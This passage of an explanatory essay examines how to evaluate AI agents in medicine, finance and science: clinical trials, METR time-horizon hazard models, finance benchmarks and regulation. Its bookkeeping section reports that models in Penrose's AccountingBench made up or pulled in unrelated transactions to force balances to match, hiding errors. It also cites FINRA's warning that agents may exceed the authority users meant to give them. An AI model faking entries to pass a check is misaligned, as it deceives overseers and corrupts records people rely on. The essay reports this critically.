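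The study showed that real patients can hold such a conversation without obvious trouble. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the conversation left them better off. Doctors stopped none of the 100 conversations, but the true share they should stop could still be as high as 3%. The clinic also excluded patients who were pregnant, had mental health complaints, didn't have English as their main language or had no computer.

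The 90% may also be somewhat too high. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the "final" diagnosis was the judgment of a clinician who may have read AMIE's list before the appointment. AMIE scored somewhat higher for these patients, though they may also have had simpler complaints.

### The trial in Kenya

Much of Kenya's primary care comes from clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether a language model helps these officers' patients. The trial took place in 16 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. As a clinician fills in the patient's record, a system called AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o and displays a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which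 the clinician can ignore. AI Consult cannot take actions, so it is not an agent, but an agent that only advises would also depend on the clinician to act on its advice.

The researchers randomised clinicians instead of patients, because a clinician who learned something from the model could also use it when treating control patients. They gave AI Consult to 52 clinicians and withheld it from 51. Between April and July 2025, these clinicians saw 9,691 patients in the trial. Research assistants who didn't know which group a patient was in phoned each patient after 3 and 14 days.

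The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. A panel of family doctors decided which cases were failures without knowing which group each patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the model (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The odds ratio is the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) with the model divided by the odds without it, so a value below 1 favours the model. The raw figures give 1.08. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues got 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

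#### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The model looks slightly harmful in the raw figures but helpful in the adjusted ones. This can happen when the two groups' patients are distributed differently across clinics. In the invented example below, clinic B has sicker patients than clinic A, and the model lowers the failure rate at both.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
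| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

The model does better in each clinic but worse in the total, because most of its patients are in clinic B. This is Simpson's paradox. The Kenyan trial had similar imbalances. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the model and only 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. Randomisation evens out these imbalances on average, but the trial had only about six clinicians per clinic, so chance could easily put most of a clinic's patients in one group.

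The adjustment gives each clinic and each clinician their own underlying failure rate and estimates the model's effect after allowing for those rates. The adjusted figure is the better guide here because the patient counts are clearly imbalanced and the trial randomised clinicians, which any sound analysis has to take into account. Also adjusting for patients' age and diagnosis, the time of the visit and the clinician's experience changed the odds ratio only slightly, to 0.72. The estimates favoured the model in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. Still, the result should be treated with caution because its direction depends on the analysis used.

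#### What the interval leaves possible

The interval for the odds ratio, 0.55 to 1.08, is compatible with anything from a 45% cut in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The result is not statistically significant, but it does not prove that the model has no effect.

The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. If the true odds ratio is 0.77, a trial with this precision would reach statistical significance only about a third of the time. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take roughly 35,000 patients.

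Preventing five failures per 1,000 patients would matter, and because GPT-4o cost about $0.04 per patient, each prevented failure would cost about $8 in model use. If GPT-4o instead caused one extra failure per 1,000, the clinics would be paying for a tool that left patients slightly worse off. The trial makes the first possibility more likely but does not rule out the second.

The study provides much less evidence about rare, severe harm. Fourteen patients with the model and 17 without it died or were hospitalized, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the model. Detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. The paper's abstract describes the model as safe, but its discussion states that the absence of a visible difference is not evidence of equal safety.

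#### Better notes without clearly better health

Experts also read the notes from 2,000 of the visits. The odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the model as without it, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. The share of feverish patients who got antibiotics correctly did not change detectably, but spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient.

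Clinicians often didn't fully follow the advice. The experts examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts judged the clinician's choice unjustified in 72% of cases. Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, which left less room for improvement, and clinicians in the two groups worked side by side and could pass on what they learned. Fourteen days is also too short to see any benefit from treating high blood pressure. A longer trial in weaker clinics might therefore find a larger effect.

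### What other randomised trials measured

Random assignment makes a comparison fair, but researchers still choose which outcome to compare. O'Sullivan and colleagues also ran a randomised trial, and they compared specialists' opinions of written assessments.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that interviewed patients waiting to see a specialist and wrote a report for the doctor. The trial included 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it. Patients who used PreA also found communication easier, and specialists rated the coordination of their care at 3.69 out of 5, compared with 1.73 for patients who didn't use it.

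The last comparison somewhat favors PreA, because the control group's reports contained only the patient's age and sex. A shorter consultation is also not necessarily better. The doctor may not have needed to repeat routine questions, or may have stopped asking them. Patients also spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so their total time went up. For a hospital with long queues, the trial is good evidence that PreA saves specialists time, but it did not measure whether patients' health improved.

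| Trial | Whom the researchers randomised | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Sullivan and colleagues | Cardiologists, across 107 past cases | Specialists' ratings of written assessments | Fewer significant errors with AMIE, 13.1% against 24.3% |
| Tao and colleagues | 2,069 patients (final analysis) | Consultation time, ease of communication, coordination of care | Consultations 29% shorter with PreA |
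| Agweyu and colleagues | 103 clinicians with 9,691 patients | Treatment failure within 14 days | Adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |

The results become less clear as the outcome measured gets closer to the patient's health. The trials tested different systems in different places, which could also explain this pattern. But the Kenyan trial shows the same pattern within a single study, since the notes clearly improved while it remained uncertain whether patients benefited.

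### When people use the model themselves

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) examined at what point people fail to benefit from a chatbot's good answers. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what care the patient needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Three groups used chatbots, one with GPT-4o, one with Llama 3 and one with Command R+. A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the health service's website.

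When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing care and were worse at naming conditions.

Some of the gap in naming conditions probably comes from the marking, which accepted an answer if any listed condition was relevant. People listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had more chances to include a relevant one. The gap in choosing care is smaller but harder to attribute to the marking, because every answer was one of five options.

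People missed out on good answers for two reasons. First, the models often lacked necessary information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left some out, and the person supplied it later in only seven of these. The models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Second, people didn't pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were relevant. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

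Exam scores and simulated patients would not have predicted this. For some conditions, the models scored above 80% on exam questions, while people using the models scored below 20% on the scenarios. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores across the scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. This is a problem for the MIRA result, which also relies on a language model to play the patient.

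The three models date from 2024, and the participants were paid £2.25 to imagine having symptoms. Both losses also look partly fixable. AMIE questions patients systematically instead of waiting for them to volunteer the facts, and its list of diagnoses included the final one for 90% of the Boston clinic's patients. People with some training are also better at using a model's suggestions. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on written cases. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one.

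### Do good case scores justify deployment?

The argument for deploying an agent on the strength of its test results is simple. The agent diagnoses at least as well as doctors, better diagnosis leads to better treatment, and so patients will be healthier if clinics use it. The conclusion follows only if five things hold between the correct answer and the patient:

1. The test cases resemble the patients the agent will meet.
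2. The agent obtains the facts that the test case supplied.
3. Somebody understands the answer and acts on it.
4. This changes what would have happened anyway.
5. The change improves health by more than the agent's wrong answers damage it.

Test cases often don't resemble real patients' messages because doctors write them in the way doctors think. For *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. Colloquialisms appeared in 59% of these messages, against 20% of the scenarios that physicians had scripted. The researchers tested whether software could pick out the 165 messages that described a hazard. To work without a doctor, a tool had to catch 80% of the hazards and clear 80% of the harmless messages. No tool did, including Claude Opus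 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the single tool with the best balance managed about 59% on each. A workflow that caught 94% of hazards flagged 878 of every 1,000 messages for a clinician to read, which saves very little work. These patients visited emergency departments about four times as often as typical adults on Medicaid, so the tools might do better with other patients.

The Oxford study shows how the second and third conditions can fail. In Kenya, the third often failed because clinicians followed most red alerts only in part or not at all. The fourth fails whenever the clinician would have made the same decision alone, which is probably most of the time in primary care. The fifth can fail because many infections clear up whatever the treatment, so correcting a mistake may not change how the patient feels two weeks later.

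Together, these losses can shrink a large advantage to a small one. Suppose clinicians would treat 100 of 1,000 patients wrongly, and a very good model gets the facts and the right answer for 70 of them. Clinicians act on half of that advice, so 35 patients get better treatment. If one in ten of those would otherwise have had a treatment failure, the model prevents 3.5 failures. If its wrong advice causes two failures in other patients, the net benefit is 1.5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. These numbers are invented, but they show why a model with excellent scores could produce an effect as small as the one in Kenya, and why a small effect doesn't prove the model is bad.

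Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that medicine doesn't require an outcome trial for everything. Hospitals adopt a better blood test without one if earlier trials have shown that treating the disease works. The same reasoning applies to some of what agents do. For example, doctors don't need a new trial to know that a patient on lisinopril should not start spironolactone without blood tests. If an agent reliably notices this combination in real patients and a doctor acts on it, existing knowledge satisfies the fifth condition. A supervised study of a few thousand patients could test the other conditions.

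This defence is much weaker for a system like AI Consult, which comments on everything from fevers to back pain. It changes many different decisions a little, some for the better and some for the worse, and no earlier trial shows their combined effect. Good case scores therefore justify moving on to supervised use, but not letting an agent treat a broad range of patients alone. For narrow tasks with well-understood treatments, they may be most of the evidence a clinic needs. Adam Mahdi, senior author of the Oxford study, made a similar point in a University of Oxford statement, comparing the testing that such systems need with the clinical trials that new drugs must pass. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, 2026) calls for benchmarks that score an agent's reasoning, the safety of its steps and its use of resources as well as its final answer. Such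 benchmarks would make the early stages of testing more informative, but they would not show whether anyone acts on the answer.

### Are trials too slow?

Developers replace models every few months, and a trial can take years. One argument against requiring outcome trials is that the model tested will always be out of use by the time the results arrive, so insisting on trials means either ignoring their evidence or keeping better models from patients.

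*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) maps 11,628 publications on language models in medicine from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 2.5% were randomised trials or other studies strong enough to support conclusions about clinical use. Of the 678 publications on agents, 7 met that standard. The average delay between a model's release and the publication of a study on it grew from about four months to eighteen, and the median randomised trial evaluated a model that was 21 months old.

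The objection is right that randomised trials often test outdated models, but the length of the trials is mostly not the cause. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 62% of randomised trials had tested a model family that its developer had discontinued, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, randomised trials lagged no further behind than other designs. That comparison is tentative because it rests on only 22 trials, but it suggests that researchers' choice of model matters more than the length of a trial. The Kenyan trial also took longer to publish than to run. It enrolled its patients in 12 weeks and followed each for two, and the results then took about 11 months to appear in a journal. Simulations can be outdated too, even though they don't have to wait for patients. The Decoder notes that MIRA ran on GPT-4o and o1-preview, which newer models had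 overtaken by the time the paper came out.

An old trial also keeps some of its value when the model changes, because a new model may give better answers but doesn't by itself make clinicians more willing to follow them or minor infections more responsive to treatment. GPT-4o's advice on red alerts in Kenya was already mostly appropriate, but clinicians fully followed it only a fifth of the time. Penda might gain more from finding out why than from a better model. Other findings do become outdated. The Decoder reports that AMIE's elaborate structure, in which a second agent checks guidelines in the background, gave a large advantage on the model Google first used and almost none on a newer one.

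Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that the model can be replaced while the trial continues. A chain of clinics could randomise clinicians to work with or without the current model and record its version at each visit. At the pace of the Kenyan trial, such a study would reach 35,000 patients in about ten months, during which the model might change once or twice. Half of the randomised trials that named a model did not specify it precisely enough to identify what they had tested, so recording the version would also be an improvement.

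The result would be an average over versions, which is what a clinic needs to decide whether to keep such a service. But the average could be good even if one version were dangerous. So clinics would still have to test each new model on stored cases before switching to it, and then monitor its first few thousand patients more closely than the rest.

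## Errors that accumulate over long tasks in finance

An agent can renew a prescription in a handful of steps. Valuing a company or closing a month's books takes it hundreds, and most of those steps use numbers from earlier ones. Suppose each step succeeds with probability $s$, errors are independent, the agent never corrects one, and a single error spoils the result. The chance that all $n$ steps succeed is then

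$$P=s^n$$

If an agent gets each step right with probability $s=99\%$, its probability $P$ of getting all 100 steps right is about 37%. At $s=99.9\%$, $P$ is about 90%. To finish 99% of its 100-step jobs correctly, the agent needs to get each step right about 99.99% of the time.

Real tasks are more forgiving in some ways. Some errors don't affect the result, such as a misread street address in a valuation, and an agent may notice a mistake before anything depends on it. If an agent that gets 99% of steps right repairs 80% of its errors in time, its chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 82%. But an agent that checks its work may also change figures that were right. If the same check spoils 1% of the correct steps, the chance falls to 30%, which is lower than with no check, because correct steps outnumber wrong ones 99 to 1.

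Errors can also grow in size. If an agent assumes that a company's income will rise by 6% a year and the right figure is 5%, its forecast is 1% too high after one year and 10% too high after ten.

### The constant-hazard model

It is hard to say how many steps a valuation has. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids the count by measuring a task by the time a person would need for it. The hazard is the chance that an agent fails in the next minute of such work, given that it hasn't failed yet. If the hazard never changes, success declines exponentially with task length, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of length $T_{50}$ then succeeds on tasks of length $t$ with probability

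$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Setting this equal to a required success rate $q$ gives the longest task the agent can do at that rate:

$$T_q=T_{50}\times\log_2(1/q)$$

An agent that completes ten-hour tasks 50% of the time completes tasks of about nine minutes 99% of the time. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that finishes Monday's work half the time finishes both Monday's and Tuesday's work a quarter of the time.

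The model also gives a rough estimate of how long a bank would have to wait for 99% reliability. The 99% length is about a seventieth of the 50% length, so it is six doublings behind. At Ord's seven-month doubling time, the 99% length reaches any given number of hours about four years after the 50% length does. At a doubling time of four months, which is closer to the recent pace, the delay is two years.

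### What METR's measurements show

Ord's data came from METR, a non-profit that gives agents software tasks and compares the results with the time skilled people took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve to each agent's successes and finds the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% or 80% success rate. These lengths measure how difficult the tasks are rather than how long the agent runs, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

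If the hazard is constant, the 80% length should be about a third of the 50% length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, METR had measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. A constant hazard would give 19 minutes at 80%, which is a good fit for such noisy data. But across models, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, reports 80% lengths that are between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% lengths.

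Claude Opus 4.5 fits the model less well. METR (2026) gives its 50% length as 4 hours 49 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% length of 93 minutes. METR's announcement of that result reported an 80% length of only 27 minutes. However, the 95% interval for the 50% length runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. At the bottom of that range, the predicted 80% length would be 35 minutes, close to the reported 27, so this one agent's result isn't enough to refute the model.

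The 50% length is harder to estimate for newer agents because they solve most of the tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% length of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take humans eight hours or more, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a plausible systematic error in them could raise or lower every agent's 50% length by a factor of 2.3, but would barely change the doubling time.

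By February 2026, Ord had withdrawn the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with one more parameter, $k$:

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/T_{50})^k},\qquad T_q=T_{50}\,\bigl(\log_2(1/q)\bigr)^{1/k}$$

The hazard is constant when $k=1$ and falls as the task goes on when $k$ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. For an agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time, using a $k$ below 1 instead of $k=1$ greatly changes the task length it can handle at the success rates that matter in finance.

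| Required success rate | Task length, constant hazard | Task length, $k=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 95% | 44 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

The 31-second figure is too uncertain to take literally. Ord points out that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and makes the 99% length about 20 times longer, so the nine-minute figure might be roughly right. METR doesn't publish a 99% length because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

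Shortening a task may also help less than either formula implies. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI and found that difficulty hardly changes as the time a human needs rises from 2 to 30 minutes. If the same is true in finance, a firm that cuts a half-hour job to five minutes may gain very little reliability.

### Does the hazard really fall?

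Suppose an agent keeps books for equal numbers of companies with clean and messy records. Each hour, it fails on 5% of the remaining jobs with clean records and 50% of those with messy records. Although these two rates stay constant, the failure rate across all remaining jobs falls from 27.5% in the first hour to 20.5% in the second and 14.8% in the third, because more of the messy jobs fail early.

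Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that no curve like METR's or Hamilton's, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that is constant or even rising within each task.

Repeated runs of the same task agree more than they would if hazards were constant. With constant hazards, even ones that differ from task to task, the length at which an agent succeeds in all of four runs should be a quarter of its ordinary length. Zhao cites a calculation by Merlet Echavarría from METR's data in which it is shorter by a factor of only about 2.4, which corresponds to a $k$ of about 1.6. METR also reports that on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

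Zhao cautions that the hazard may rise as a task goes on, or that human time may be a loose measure of difficulty. Zhao also notes that runs sharing a fault in the test set-up will agree for that reason alone. In METR's newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

How this dispute is resolved determines whether a firm should break a long job into parts that each start fresh. Suppose an agent completes a ten-hour job half the time, and the job is split into four equal parts that must all succeed. If $k$ is 0.6, every fresh start brings back the risky opening phase, and the chance of success falls to 30%. The chance stays at 50% if the hazard is constant, and rises to 74% if $k$ is 1.6. If the apparent decline in hazard comes from a mixture of clean and messy companies, finding out which companies are messy before assigning them matters more than splitting the job.

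### Noticing and repairing mistakes

Ord took the good fit of the constant hazard as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compared transcripts of failed runs by a 2023 GPT-4 model and a later model, and found that the later one adapted to its mistakes much more often instead of repeating an action that hadn't worked. Both struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to seek out information nobody had pointed them to.

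Software gives such feedback all the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models did worse on the ones that needed judgment. When models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. However, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline above its bar on such tasks, compared with clearly below it a year ago.

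Everyday work also seems to be harder than test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about their research work. For September, the extrapolation gives an 80% length of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compares the same models, the gap shrinks to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Some of the tasks that staff give agents may also be impossible, which would widen the gap. Even so, a factor of 33 is too big for a bank to ignore when it uses a task length from a chart of software tests.

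In finance, bookkeeping has many built-in checks, such as comparing the ledger with the bank statement, but a valuation has few because nobody can look up the right growth rate.

### Questions about company filings

The Finance Agent benchmark from Vals AI, a company that tests language models, covers work that a bank would give an entry-level analyst. Agents have to find answers to questions in company filings. The Decoder reported that when the first version came out in 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o3, got 48.3% of answers correct at an average cost of $3.69 per answer. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led *Finance Agent v1.1* with 64.37%. Models did best at simple retrieval of facts and figures.

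Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, which has 927 questions, is harder than the first version. In June, no model scored above 58% even with credit for partly correct answers, and every model scored below 46% when answers had to be perfect. In the two hardest categories, financial modelling and precedents, the best score was 23%. By August 30, the top score with partial credit had reached 60.60%, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a buyer's guide from a vendor of research software. Claude Fable 5.2, released ten weeks later, may well do better.

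An error here is a missing or wrong part of an answer. Errors carry over between steps within a question, since an agent that opens last year's filing by mistake will take every figure from it, but they don't carry over to the next question. The two scoring rules give a rough idea of how much errors carry over. If a typical answer had two parts and each were independently right 58% of the time, only 34% of answers would be perfect. With five parts, it would be 7%. The best strict score is probably not far below the 46% ceiling, so the parts of an answer tend to be right or wrong together. Some of this must be because questions vary in difficulty, but a single early mistake that made everything after it wrong would have the same effect.

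Partial credit is the less useful measure for a bank, because an analyst who receives four correct figures and one wrong one has to check all five to find the error. AllMind also describes BigFinanceBench, which grades the derivation and the final answer separately, so a buyer can at least see whether a correct total came from correct steps or from two mistakes that cancelled out.

### Closing the books for a year

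To close a month's books, an accountant records every transaction, sorts it into the right account, and checks that the balances agree with bank statements and other outside records. In 2025, the start-up Penrose tested whether language models could close the books month after month. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that the test, AccountingBench, used one year of data from a real business.

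Penrose counted any difference between a model's account balances and a human accountant's as an error. The strongest models, from Anthropic and xAI, stayed above 95% accuracy in the first months, which is close to what a company might accept, but fell below 85% over the year. Some of the other models stopped before finishing one month.

Of all the finance tests, this one shows most clearly how errors carry forward, because each month opens with the previous month's closing balances. Suppose a company pays $12,000 in January for a year's insurance. The agent should record $1,000 as an expense each month and carry the rest as an asset. If it records the whole sum as an expense in January, that month's profit is $11,000 too low, every later month's is $1,000 too high, and the balance sheet is wrong until December. The recorded bank balance still matches the bank statement throughout, so the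 most obvious check doesn't reveal the error.

That error disappears by the end of the year, but others accumulate. If an agent makes the same $1,000 mistake in the same direction every month and nobody corrects it, the accounts are out by $12,000 after a year. If the mistakes are equally large but random in direction, they partly cancel, and the typical total error is about $3,500. A consistent mistake therefore distorts the accounts more than random ones of the same size, although it is easier to fix once an auditor has spotted the pattern.

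Most troublingly, Penrose found that when balances didn't agree with the bank's records, models sometimes brought in unrelated transactions, or made some up, until the totals matched. This removed the only sign of the original error and added a false entry, and both carried over into the next month. Reconciliation works with human bookkeepers partly because most of them know that forcing a balance can get them fired. An agent that only has to pass the check treats it as another obstacle, so its cleanest-looking accounts are the least trustworthy because it has forced them to balance.

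The models in the test are more than a year old, and today's would presumably do better on each month's books. But errors carry forward because each month starts from the previous month's balances, and better models won't change that. To measure how much of an agent's error is carried over from earlier months, a firm can run the year twice, once letting the agent continue from its own balances and once giving it correct books at the start of each month. Good results in the second run are only weak evidence of how the agent would do if left alone for a year.

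### Trading at live prices

Past prices are a poor test of a trading agent because the model's training data may include what happened next. A live test avoids this problem. In autumn 2025, the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained 22% and a DeepSeek model gained 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%, and GPT-5 lost the most.

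A larger test began in April 2026 at the University of Hong Kong (HKU) business school. *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues, describes a contest between leading models in live currency markets. Ten agents traded at once, and according to HKU, each had US$100,000 and the same tools, market data and leverage (trading with borrowed money, which multiplies gains and losses).

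Errors are hard to define in such a test because luck can make a sensible trade lose money or a reckless one profitable, so the account's value measures luck as well as skill. If ten agents had no skill and their returns varied with a standard deviation of 10%, the best of them would be expected to finish about 15% up. One run per model therefore can't show whether the winner would win again. To find out, the researchers would need to give each model many separate accounts or let the contest run for years.

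An agent that loses money has less capital for later trades, so it can only place smaller ones. If it loses 63% of its money, it needs a gain of 170% to get back to where it started. Leverage speeds up these losses. If an agent holds ten dollars of currency for each dollar of its own, it loses half its capital when the price moves 5% against it. If the broker then closes the position, the agent doesn't gain from a later recovery in the price.

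### Knight Capital

In τ-bench's simulated airline, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and the amounts were small. In a market, small errors can add up to large losses, because software can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone checks. Trades are also binding. US share trades settle one business day later, and a firm that buys shares by mistake generally has to sell them at whatever price it can get.

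A trading program that used no AI nearly destroyed Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in an October 2013 order. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened on August 1, a signal meant for the new code activated an old function on the eighth server that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the counter that tracked the total.

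While handling 212 customer orders, the server sent millions of orders into the market, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million and needed a rescue within days.

Before trading began, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that worked, which activated the old function there too. An agent's check can do similar harm when it changes a correct step to a wrong one.

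An agent could cause a similar loss without any missing code if it misread the result of its last order as a failure and tried again. The size of the loss would then depend mainly on how much the agent could trade before something stopped it, and hardly at all on its success rate per order.

### What supervisors ask for

For 15 years, US banks followed guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. Under this guidance, a bank should have evidence that a model's design is sound, that the bank monitors the model in use, and that the model's outputs hold up against what actually happened. People who didn't build the model should challenge all of this evidence. For an agent that extracts figures from filings, the bank can check outputs simply by keeping the figures and comparing a sample with the audited accounts.

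In April 2026, bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI because, they said, these are new and changing quickly. A bank therefore has detailed guidance for a statistical model that predicts loan losses, but not for an agent that reads the borrower's accounts. It still has a general duty to operate safely, and it can choose to apply the old tests to agents. The regulators are right that a framework designed for fixed formulas doesn't fit a model that takes a different route each time, but comparing outputs with outcomes works for any system and would have exposed the drift in Penrose's books.

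FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, warns in its 2026 oversight report (published in December 2025) that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and take many steps that are hard to trace afterwards. It suggests that firms record what an agent does, restrict which systems it can reach and decide where a person must approve. This is mostly evidence about how to control agents. A supervisor can use a complete log to find the step that went wrong, but not to tell how often such errors happen.

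The Monetary Authority of Singapore went further in November 2025, when it proposed guidelines that explicitly cover generative AI and agents. A financial institution would have to list its AI systems and rate each by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. Systems with higher ratings would need more testing before use and closer monitoring afterwards. The proposal comes closest to requiring reliability in proportion to harm, but like the American documents it sets no maximum error rate.

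The firmest requirement is the SEC's market access rule, which is older than the others and isn't specific to AI. A broker must have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look erroneous, and its chief executive must certify those controls every year. Knight paid $12 million for violating the rule. The rule applies whatever produces the orders, so a broker can comply without estimating an agent's hazard. The controls would stop a runaway trading agent within seconds if the limits were set sensibly. There is no equivalent for an agent that records a year's insurance in the wrong month, where each entry is small and the books still match the bank balance.

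## Results that can and cannot be checked in science

Some scientific results can be checked far better than a company's books can be checked against its bank balance. If an agent reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to confirm it, regardless of how the agent found them or how often it is wrong about other things. A result is checkable if someone can easily establish that it is correct without trusting whoever produced it.

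An agent's finding that people who sleep less have higher blood pressure cannot be checked by rerunning the agent's code, which only confirms that the code produces the reported number. The association may still come from badly cleaned data, or from age, which affects both sleep and blood pressure. Settling the question takes new data and months of work, and the answer still has a margin of error.

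### When one success in 100 is enough

Suppose an agent finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts, and that the checker is sound, which means it never accepts a wrong proof. A mathematician can then run the agent until something passes. If the attempts are independent and succeed with probability $p$, and each costs $c$ to make and $v$ to check, a correct proof costs on average

$$\frac{c+v}{p}$$

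With $p=1\%$, one success takes 100 attempts on average, which cost $5,100 at $50 an attempt and $1 a check. The chance of at least one success is 63% within 100 attempts and 95% within 300. The checker rejects every failed attempt, so the failures mislead nobody. If the proof is worth $10,000, the agent is worth running at any success rate above about 0.5%. A clinic can't use an agent this way for prescriptions, because it has no checker to pick out the one good renewal in 100.

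The argument works only if the 1% rate applies to the specific problem being attempted. It therefore works for an agent whose results vary from one attempt to the next, but not for one that fails on the same problems every time.

A checker does more harm by accepting wrong proofs than by rejecting correct ones. If one in 100 of an agent's proofs is correct and the checker rejects half of the correct ones, the mathematician needs an average of 200 attempts instead of 100 to get a correct proof that passes. If the checker instead accepts 1% of the wrong proofs, only about half of the proofs that pass are correct.

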